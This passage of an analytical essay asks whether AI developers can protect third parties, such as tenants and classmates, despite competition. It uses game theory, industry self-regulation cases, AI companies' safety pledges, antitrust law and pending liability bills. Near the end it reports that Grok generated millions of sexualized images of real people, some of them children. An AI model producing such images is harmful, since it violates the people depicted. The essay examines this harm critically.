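Sales figures cannot settle the moral premise that a developer has a duty to refuse. But the dispute makes it harder to assume that governments will take over protecting third parties, since the government was the customer asking for less protection. AFPI, a conservative think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, would answer that this is as it should be. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline military business but can't expect to keep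 a private veto over lawful operations once it has accepted the work. On that view, Anthropic was entitled to leave but not to set its own terms for staying, although Amodei had offered to help with a handover.

The people Anthropic wanted to protect were also unusual third parties because many of them could reward the company themselves. Millions of Americans who might fear government surveillance use chatbots. The tenant, by contrast, is one person who may not use an assistant at all.

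Most customers who dislike a protection can take only their own money elsewhere. The Pentagon could also order thousands of contractors to stop buying from the developer, and its chief could count on the president's support. An ordinary developer that protects third parties won't receive that kind of punishment or the wave of sympathy that followed it, so it probably has less to lose and less to gain than the developer in this dispute did.

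## Whether developers can agree on a common standard

Reputation gives a well-known developer a good reason to refuse the student but hardly any reason to mention the tenant's $4,000. If all the leading developers agreed to mention it, a landlord who disliked the remark could not avoid it by switching between them, and none of them would lose customers to the others. The agreement would set a common minimum standard without a law requiring it. Whether the agreement lasts depends on what a company gains by breaking it while others keep it. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on.

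### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each protect third parties or drop the protection. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B protects | B drops protection |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops protection | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B protects third parties, A gets 3 by protecting them and 5 by dropping the protection, because A wins over the customers who dislike the protection. If B drops the protection, A gets 0 by protecting and 1 by dropping it. Dropping is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both drop the protection and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promising to protect doesn't help much, since each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

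The second table differs only in what a developer gets by undercutting a protective rival, which falls from 5 to 2.

| | B protects | B drops protection |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A drops protection | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice to protect third parties or drop the protection. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt. If A thinks B will protect with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from protecting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from dropping, so it protects when *p* is above one half. Believable promises can get both developers to protect, because neither wants to break its promise if it expects the other to keep its own.

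The first game becomes the second if developers care about causing harm but don't feel responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the first table counts only money, and each developer would give up 3 points to avoid causing harm. If A drops the protection while B keeps it, tenants lose money because of A, so A's payoff falls from 5 to 2, as in the second table. If B has already dropped the protection and every landlord can go to B, A feels no responsibility and still gets 1. The developers who would each refuse the student if they expected the others to refuse were in this position. The replacement excuse is therefore less of an obstacle to an agreement than to a company acting alone.

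Both tables are based on the assumption that developers would rather all protect third parties than all drop the protection. That is plausible for sexual images of classmates, which no large company wants to be known for producing. It may be false for the landlord's letters. If developers care little about tenants and would all earn slightly more without the remark, they face no dilemma and none of them wants an agreement, even though the tenants lose.

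Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Amanda Askell later co-wrote Anthropic's constitution. They argued that companies racing to release AI systems might spend less on safety than any of them would like. They also argued that a company is more likely to cooperate when it is more confident that others will, gains more if everyone does, loses less if it cooperates alone, gains less by exploiting others' restraint, and loses more if nobody cooperates.

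A remark about a tenant's payment does fairly well on two of these. A developer loses few customers if only its assistant makes the remark, and gains few if its assistant omits the remark while rivals' assistants make it. The remark does worse on shared gain, because the money goes to tenants rather than developers.

Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though being first to market matters a great deal to them. They answered that regulation, liability and customers' reactions have made selling unsafe drugs expensive. These pressures do little to prevent the landlord's letters, which are legal and harm someone who isn't a customer. Their paper is mainly about how companies build and test systems, where a head start can be valuable. A developer whose assistant stops mentioning relocation payments gains no head start, because rivals can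 copy the change within weeks.

### Meeting the same rivals again

Developers compete for years, so a company that cheats faces its rivals' reaction later. Let *T* be what a developer gets in one round by undercutting a protective rival, *R* what each gets when both protect, and *P* what each gets when neither does. In the first table these are 5, 3 and 1. Let δ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. If δ is 0.9, three points in the next round are worth 2.7 now.

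Suppose each developer protects until the other stops, and then never protects again. Keeping to the agreement is worth

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* from then on:

*T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

Keeping to it is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With these numbers, δ must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A company that plans moderately far ahead will therefore keep to the agreement, although it would cheat if there were only one round. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if each developer expects the other to cheat, both will.

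Hidden cheating is harder to deter. If a developer that cheats collects *T* for *n* rounds before anyone notices, δ*ⁿ*, rather than δ, must be at least 0.5. With quarterly rounds and a δ of 0.9, the agreement survives if rivals discover cheating within six quarters but not if it takes seven. Cheating would be easier to detect in public assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, since anyone can send them the landlord's request and read the answer the same day. Outsiders can't easily check an assistant inside a property-management firm's own software, so developers would be most tempted to cheat in their sales to businesses.

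More companies also make an agreement harder to keep. In an extreme case, a company that undercuts the others takes all the business the group had shared, and no company makes a profit once the agreement collapses. For the agreement to hold among *n* equal companies, δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. The case of AI assistants is less extreme, since few customers would leave a developer because its assistant protects third parties, but it still helps that there are only a handful of leading developers.

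Outsiders who release open-weight models are a different problem, because they haven't joined the agreement and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. If such models eliminate half the benefit of the agreement, *R* falls from 3 to 2 and δ must be at least 0.75. If they eliminate all of it, *R* equals *P* and members gain nothing by cooperating. For harms that require the best models, the agreement can still be worth keeping during the months before open-weight models catch up. If new competitors rarely appear, members can also expect their agreement to last, which makes cheating less attractive.

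When an agreement protects third parties, retaliating against a rival that breaks it can harm the people it protects. If Anthropic responded to a cheating rival by dropping its own remark to landlords, tenants would suffer for what the rival did. This differs from price-fixing, where customers benefit from the price war that follows when companies fall out. A penalty that falls on the cheating developer, such as losing a certificate or facing public criticism, would be better. Rivals should also be slow to retaliate, because an assistant chooses its words partly at random and one bad letter does not prove that its developer has changed the policy. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, so that an error doesn't lead to growing distrust.

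### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Companies tried such agreements long before AI. In *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered ethical codes as one remedy for pollution and for sellers who know more than their customers. He pointed out that a code might benefit every firm if all of them kept it, but each would still gain by cheating, and would gain more the better the others behaved. He still thought codes could be useful, especially where law is too clumsy to deal with the details.

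The American chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its trade association required members to take part. Codes like this appear mainly in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy, according to Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes. Public distrust gives companies a shared reason to improve, but it also gives the worst companies a reason to join and then do nothing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses both this problem and free riding, in which firms that do little benefit from the better reputation others have earned.

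King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Members did not clean up faster than other chemical firms, and if anything they improved more slowly. The program had no explicit penalties, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without them. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found collective action problems in the program.

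Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had more mixed results. In 2013 they found that plants owned by participating firms released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms. But in a companion study they found that the program had cut accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. A serious accident costs the company money and attracts reporters at once, while a gradual release of chemicals, which the landlord's letters more closely resemble, may hurt neighbors who never learn the cause.

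The industry eventually changed the program. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. King looks back on this research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care improve. He writes that successful programs have in common pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a place for members to debate and revise the rules.

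American nuclear operators did much better. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant, and the heads of the power companies hear one another's grades. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can shut a plant down, backs INPO. Askell and colleagues suggest that this backing may explain why people generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care.

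INPO probably succeeded for other reasons too. Nuclear operators expected a second accident anywhere in the country to threaten all their businesses. There were only a few dozen operators, and none could run a reactor outside the system. When they founded INPO, most were also local monopolies with regulated prices, so a careful company did not lose customers to a careless one. These reasons should make us cautious about expecting the same success among AI companies.

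But the lack of competition may have mattered less than it seems. About half of America's commercial reactors later passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those reactors did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. The inspectors, the insurer and the regulator were already in place when the reactors changed hands.

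A catastrophe caused by AI would probably threaten every leading developer, as a nuclear meltdown threatens every plant operator. Widespread anger about sexual images of classmates might too. A scandal about relocation payments seems very unlikely to shut down any developer's data centers.

### What AI companies have promised one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on testing and security, and its members have agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. It resembles the early Responsible Care program more than INPO because it does not grade or punish its members.

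At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework with its own thresholds for when a severe risk becomes intolerable and its plan for staying below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

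By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework, according to METR, a research organization that tests AI models. That is a fair result for a promise without penalties, but the companies set their own thresholds and judged their own compliance. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was honoring them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

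### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Under its safety policy, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

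In a repeated game, such a clause can support cooperation, because a rival that lowers its standards knows it won't keep its advantage for long. But the rival may also read the clause as permission, since OpenAI has said in advance that others' bad conduct would justify lowering its own standards. OpenAI's four conditions limit the damage to the public, but they also weaken the threat, since a company that promises to stay safer than its rival leaves the rival with part of its advantage.

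Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its commitment to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would fall behind. These are the futility and elimination claims, made by a company that many people considered the most careful in the industry.

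An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The change seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had signed. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. These doubts matter in an assurance game, where each company protects third parties only if it is confident enough that the others will too. But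 a promise that a company would abandon under pressure was never good evidence of what it would do, so an honest conditional promise may be worth more.

A company that pauses could lose most of its business, while one whose assistant mentions a relocation payment loses only a few annoyed landlords. Anthropic's retreat from a pause is therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep protections that put so little business at risk.

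A few months later, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop for a time if its closest competitors verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Those are the preferences of a player in an assurance game. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four largest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

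We can't tell from such statements which game the companies are in. A company that wants to slow down if others do will say so, but a company that would secretly speed up has reason to say the same, since it benefits if its rivals believe it and slow down. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause collected tens of thousands of signatures, and as Felstead notes, no developer paused. Verification would separate the two kinds of company, because only the kind that wants to slow down would welcome it. Verifying a pause requires looking inside other companies' data centers, whereas anyone with an internet connection can check whether an assistant makes a remark to landlords.

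### Which harms the promises cover

Nearly all these promises concern catastrophes. Anthropic (2026) describes its scaling policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Disinformation has become less central to OpenAI's framework, whose 2025 version made testing for it voluntary, according to Fortune. The Seoul commitments also deal with severe risks. A developer could therefore keep all these promises and still let its assistant write the landlord's letters.

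Other agreements protect the classmate somewhat better. In April 2024, ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, adopted principles drawn up with the child-protection group Thorn to keep their models from producing sexual material involving children. That September, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily committed to the White House that they would test their models to guard against producing sexual images of people without consent. These agreements have no penalties either. But the companies that signed already had good reasons to refuse such requests, so they were probably in something close to an assurance game, and a public statement may have been enough. The makers of apps built to undress people in photographs have no reason to sign.

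No comparable agreement seems to cover lawful, moderate harm such as the tenant's loss. Developers may find it easier to agree on preventing catastrophes because they would suffer from them too. Moderate harm is also harder to define. A ban on sexual images of a real person without consent can be stated in one sentence, but a rule about landlords would have to specify which payments an assistant should mention, in which cities, and how sure it must be that the tenant doesn't already know about them.

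### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a court might treat a joint pause as illegal *per se*, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

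An agreement made with good intentions may be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, so an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition harmed the public.

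A pact between developers to protect tenants would depend on a similar claim, that competition for landlords' business leads assistants to do harm. The *Engineers* judgment did leave room for ethical norms that regulate and promote competition. A joint rule against misleading users about what an assistant does might qualify, because it would help customers compare products. A joint rule that protects tenants at landlords' expense is harder to present that way, because the consumer is the landlord, not the tenant. The Mercatus Center, commenting on a federal inquiry into collaboration between competitors, said the central question was whether an agreement would reduce consumer welfare.

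An agreement about the student's picture should be safer, since it would mostly rule out something that many laws already forbid. But companies would still have to be careful about how they enforce it. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copied designs. It held that the copying did not justify the boycott, even if the copying was unlawful.

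The legal risk of a common standard depends on its design. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test still restricts another's output. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most legal risk. He points out that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pact effective but also help a plaintiff prove it exists.

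In an assurance game, developers may need only to publish their rules, watch what others do and respond separately, which the law hardly restricts. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires monitoring and penalties, which a lawyer would tell them to avoid.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in contact for several weeks. The question of whether developers can agree on a common standard reached court on September 18, 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

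*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and cites no leaked documents. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and it treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* adds that the plaintiffs expect a slowdown to make paid subscriptions less valuable. A landlord could make the same complaint, on a very small scale, if developers agreed that their assistants would mention relocation payments.

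Officials reacted coldly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* covers a similar reaction from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

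Suspicion of a common standard is reasonable, because an expensive one can keep out small competitors and established companies have often used safety as a pretext. But companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the work on a standard. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves them more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested a standard-setting organization, and others mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing the *Engineers* case.

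Uncertainty about the law can stop companies from cooperating even when the law would allow it. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March that fear of antitrust scrutiny discourages companies from working together on safety. A company may reasonably not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages over a remark in a letter.

### The Dutch chicken agreement and European guidance

In the Netherlands, a regulator blocked an agreement on common minimum standards for chicken. Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had planned the agreement, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. Under it, by 2020 supermarkets would sell fresh chicken only from birds that met the standards, which included slower growth and fewer antibiotics. The chickens are clearly third parties, since they bear the harm but aren't customers who can switch to another seller.

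In 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, found that the plan broke competition rules. Shoppers surveyed by its researchers valued the improvements at about 82 cents per kilogram, while the improvements would cost about €1.46. ACM counted the chickens' welfare only as far as shoppers were willing to pay for it. By the same method, a regulator would value a remark to landlords at whatever the users of assistants would pay to have tenants told, which could be far less than $4,000 per tenant.

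ACM's *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'* reports that companies launched their own initiatives after the decision, that the faster-growing breeds practically disappeared from supermarket shelves, and that shops offered more animal-friendly chicken than ever before. Rivals thus raised standards without an agreement, which suggests that the industry was not in a strict prisoner's dilemma, or at least did not stay in one.

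ACM had an interest in showing that its decision had done no harm, and we can't know how the agreement would have worked. The chicken market also differed from the market for AI assistants. Campaigners had spent years shaming supermarkets over fast-growing chickens, and a label with one to three stars showed shoppers how the bird had lived. No label shows anyone how an assistant treats tenants. Even if one did, the landlord would have to choose an assistant that might lose him $4,000, while a shopper pays only a little more for better chicken.

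The European Commission has since made such agreements easier. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which can cover human rights and animal welfare. A joint standard is unlikely to raise concerns if the process is open to all competitors, nobody has to join, members may go further than the standard, they exchange no unnecessary sensitive information, and everyone has fair access to the result. It must also meet one of two further conditions: either the members' combined market share is no more than 20%, or the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

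The leading AI developers together have far more than 20% of the market, so a European agreement on assistants would have to meet the last condition. A standard for refusing sexual images of real people should meet it easily, because few legitimate customers would notice any loss. A remark about a relocation payment would hardly change the price of a subscription, though a landlord might say it made the product worse.

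If the standard did restrict competition, the developers who adopted it would have to show that consumers got a fair share of the benefits. Benefits to people outside the market count only if those people largely overlap with the product's customers. Benefits to tenants might count for a general assistant, because many of its users rent their homes. But an app sold only to property managers would have almost no tenants among its customers, even though tenants most need the remark there.

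## Whether the task must fall to regulation

A government can impose a standard that competition law might stop rivals from agreeing on. If the law makes every developer refuse the student's picture, refusing no longer sends customers to a competitor. This is the appeal of the inference in premise 5: if no developer can protect third parties alone, only a rule that binds all of them can, so the task belongs to whoever can make that rule. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring a bill on advanced AI, starts from a similar idea in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

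### Why the need for a law does not release developers

People use this inference to argue both that we need regulation and that developers owe third parties nothing until it comes. The evidence on displacement supports the first claim quite well. Suppose leading assistants refuse 1,000 students and 600 of them obtain the picture from other tools. The refusals prevent 400 pictures. If a law then closes enough of the other tools that only 300 students succeed, it prevents 300 more. The developers could not have prevented those 300 by themselves, but the 400 they did prevent still matter.

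To reach the second conclusion, we would have to show that a developer acting alone can't prevent any harm to third parties, but the evidence suggests only that it can't prevent all of it.

The second conclusion also assumes that only one party can have a duty at a time. Suppose a dye works is poisoning a village's well with its waste, in a country with no law on pollution. The legislature ought to pass one, but the owner, who knows about the well, ought to do something in the meantime, even if other dye works along the river are just as careless. He can fairly say that he can't afford the most expensive filter while his competitors use none, but that doesn't free him of every duty to the villagers.

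A law can also take a long time to arrive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most of the measures in Jacobs's bill would take 18 months to start, and Congress has not passed it. None of the bills discussed below would clearly require an assistant to mention a relocation payment, so a developer that waits for a law before protecting the tenant may never do so.

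### Bans, lawsuits and compulsory testing

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer earned 5 points by undercutting a protective rival and 3 by keeping its own protection. If every offender were caught, a ban with a fine of more than 2 points would make undercutting the worse choice. But regulators miss many offenders, so the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed 2 points. A 20-point fine is too small if the regulator catches one offender in twenty, because the expected penalty is 1 point, but it is large enough if the regulator catches one in five, which raises the expected penalty to 4. The developers then don't need to trust one another, because each has its own reason to comply.

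A ban suits the student's request, which is easy to define and which almost nobody has a good reason to make, but it is a poor fit for the landlord's letters.

A better law for the tenant would regulate landlords rather than assistants, requiring landlords to mention the payment in any letter that encourages a tenant to leave. A landlord who left it out would break the law whether he wrote the letter with or without ChatGPT, and an assistant that refuses to help people break the law would have to mention the payment. That would solve the tenant's problem, but only because somebody had noticed it. Assistants encounter thousands of kinds of lawful harm, most of them too small or too new for any legislature to have debated.

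Liability works differently, because the people harmed enforce it. If they can sue a permissive rival, it has to pay for the harm it causes and loses some of its advantage. Contracts can't give bystanders this protection because, as a reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out in a comment, a bystander injured by an AI system never agreed to any terms with its developer.

Under *strict liability*, the injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a supporter of this approach responds to the objection that it would inhibit innovation by saying that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The supporter adds that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, instead of which boxes to check to satisfy an attorney general.

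Suppose the maker of an undressing app earns $10 from each student who uses it to make a picture of a classmate. If one classmate in 500 wins $50,000 in court, each picture costs the company $100 on average, and it will either add a safeguard or close. If only one in 10,000 wins, the average cost is $5 and the business survives. Liability also removes the excuse that someone else would have caused the same injury, since courts generally don't accept it from the person who did cause it.

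The tenant has a much weaker case. Under strict liability, the tenant would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to show an injury that the law recognizes, and the landlord was allowed to send those letters. Even if the law did recognize the loss, the tenant would have to find out that an assistant had written the letters, and few lawyers would take a $4,000 case. A model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, allows class actions and gives victims six years from the discovery of an injury. Provisions like these would help people who discover small losses late, if the law recognized those losses as injuries.

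When a business builds its product on another company's model, a court also has to decide who pays. The group's model bill on product liability would let victims sue developers, distributors and deploying businesses together, and each would pay a share based on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also cancel contracts in which a large developer shifts its liability onto a smaller company. Without this rule, the developer of the model behind an undressing app could make the app's owner promise to cover any damages, and would have little reason to care what the app did.

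Compulsory testing and disclosure subject companies to outside tests they would never volunteer for, without forbidding anything. A law could require every maker of an image generator to publish how often the tool produces sexual images of real people. Schools and app stores could then avoid the worst tools, though customers who want such images could use the same figures to find those tools.

Lawmakers can combine the three instruments or trade one for another. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a policy group, calls liability a "stick" and describes a "carrot" that gives developers immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure. Under that trade, the classmate would give up the right to sue and get only a published report in exchange. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), writing about a proposed framework for frontier AI, argues that liability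 for severe harms is "what would give the other obligations consequences".

### What the law covers in December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document these models, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable ones. One landlord's letters would never count as a systemic risk, but a model that made fake nude images of millions of people might, though the Commission would have to make that case.

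In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest AI developers and deal with catastrophes. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the deaths, injuries or property damage in a catastrophe must come from a "single incident". California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If 250,000 tenants each lost $4,000, the total would also be $1 billion, but it would come from 250,000 separate incidents.

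Neither state went as far as an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later bills focused on transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 and dropped its provisions on developers' liability.

Federal law protects the classmate a little better. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It was the only enacted law in an August 2026 tracker of federal AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026). But the act targets people who publish such images and platforms that host them. A student who makes the picture and keeps it on a phone has not published it, and the company whose tool made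 it may have broken no federal law, unless the classmate is a child.

Congress is considering much more. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three newer or revised proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

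- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarizes, relied on independent audits, incident reports and published risk plans.
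- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The last provision comes closest to the subject of the competitive argument, but the word "unintended" narrows it. It fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's network while working on something else. It doesn't fit the landlord's letters or the student's picture, because the users intended both. If courts looked at the developer's intentions instead, a company whose safeguard failed might be liable for the picture, while one that never built a safeguard could argue that its model had worked as designed. Congress would have to word the final text carefully to avoid that odd result.

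Other proposals have similar gaps. Trahan has also drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would make a developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken "all possible care" (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). But the Senate Judiciary Committee titles the relevant section "Developer Liability for Harm to Business or Consumer", so it is less clear what a bystander like the classmate could claim.

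The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, has the broadest wording. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would place a duty of care on developers and deploying businesses to prevent foreseeable harm. The tenant's loss is foreseeable, but it is again unclear whether it counts as harm in the legal sense.

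### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok became the most visible permissive product so far. A new editing feature let users of Musk's social network X alter photographs of real people with prompts such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok's account then posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini.

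*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, used a broader definition and estimated just over 3 million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. Its estimates came from a sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualized images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok made from a text prompt alone.

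Grok grew at first despite the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that its share of the American chatbot market rose in January, and Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. By spring the growth had reversed, according to Social Media Today and Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

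| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Images posted by Grok's account on X (Conger and colleagues) | 311,762 in the nine days before December 31 | more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 |
| Share of the US chatbot market (Reuters) | 14% in December | 17.8% in January |
| Monthly app downloads (Social Media Today) | more than 20 million in January | about 8.3 million in April |
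| World rank by daily app users (Aaj News) | second in January | fifth in April |

These figures give the competitive argument some support, since permissiveness may well have attracted users and public anger did not cancel the gain. But an analyst quoted by Reuters thought X's promotion of Grok was the main reason for its growth. The later fall also has several possible causes, since X had restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users, engineers were leaving, and rivals were improving.

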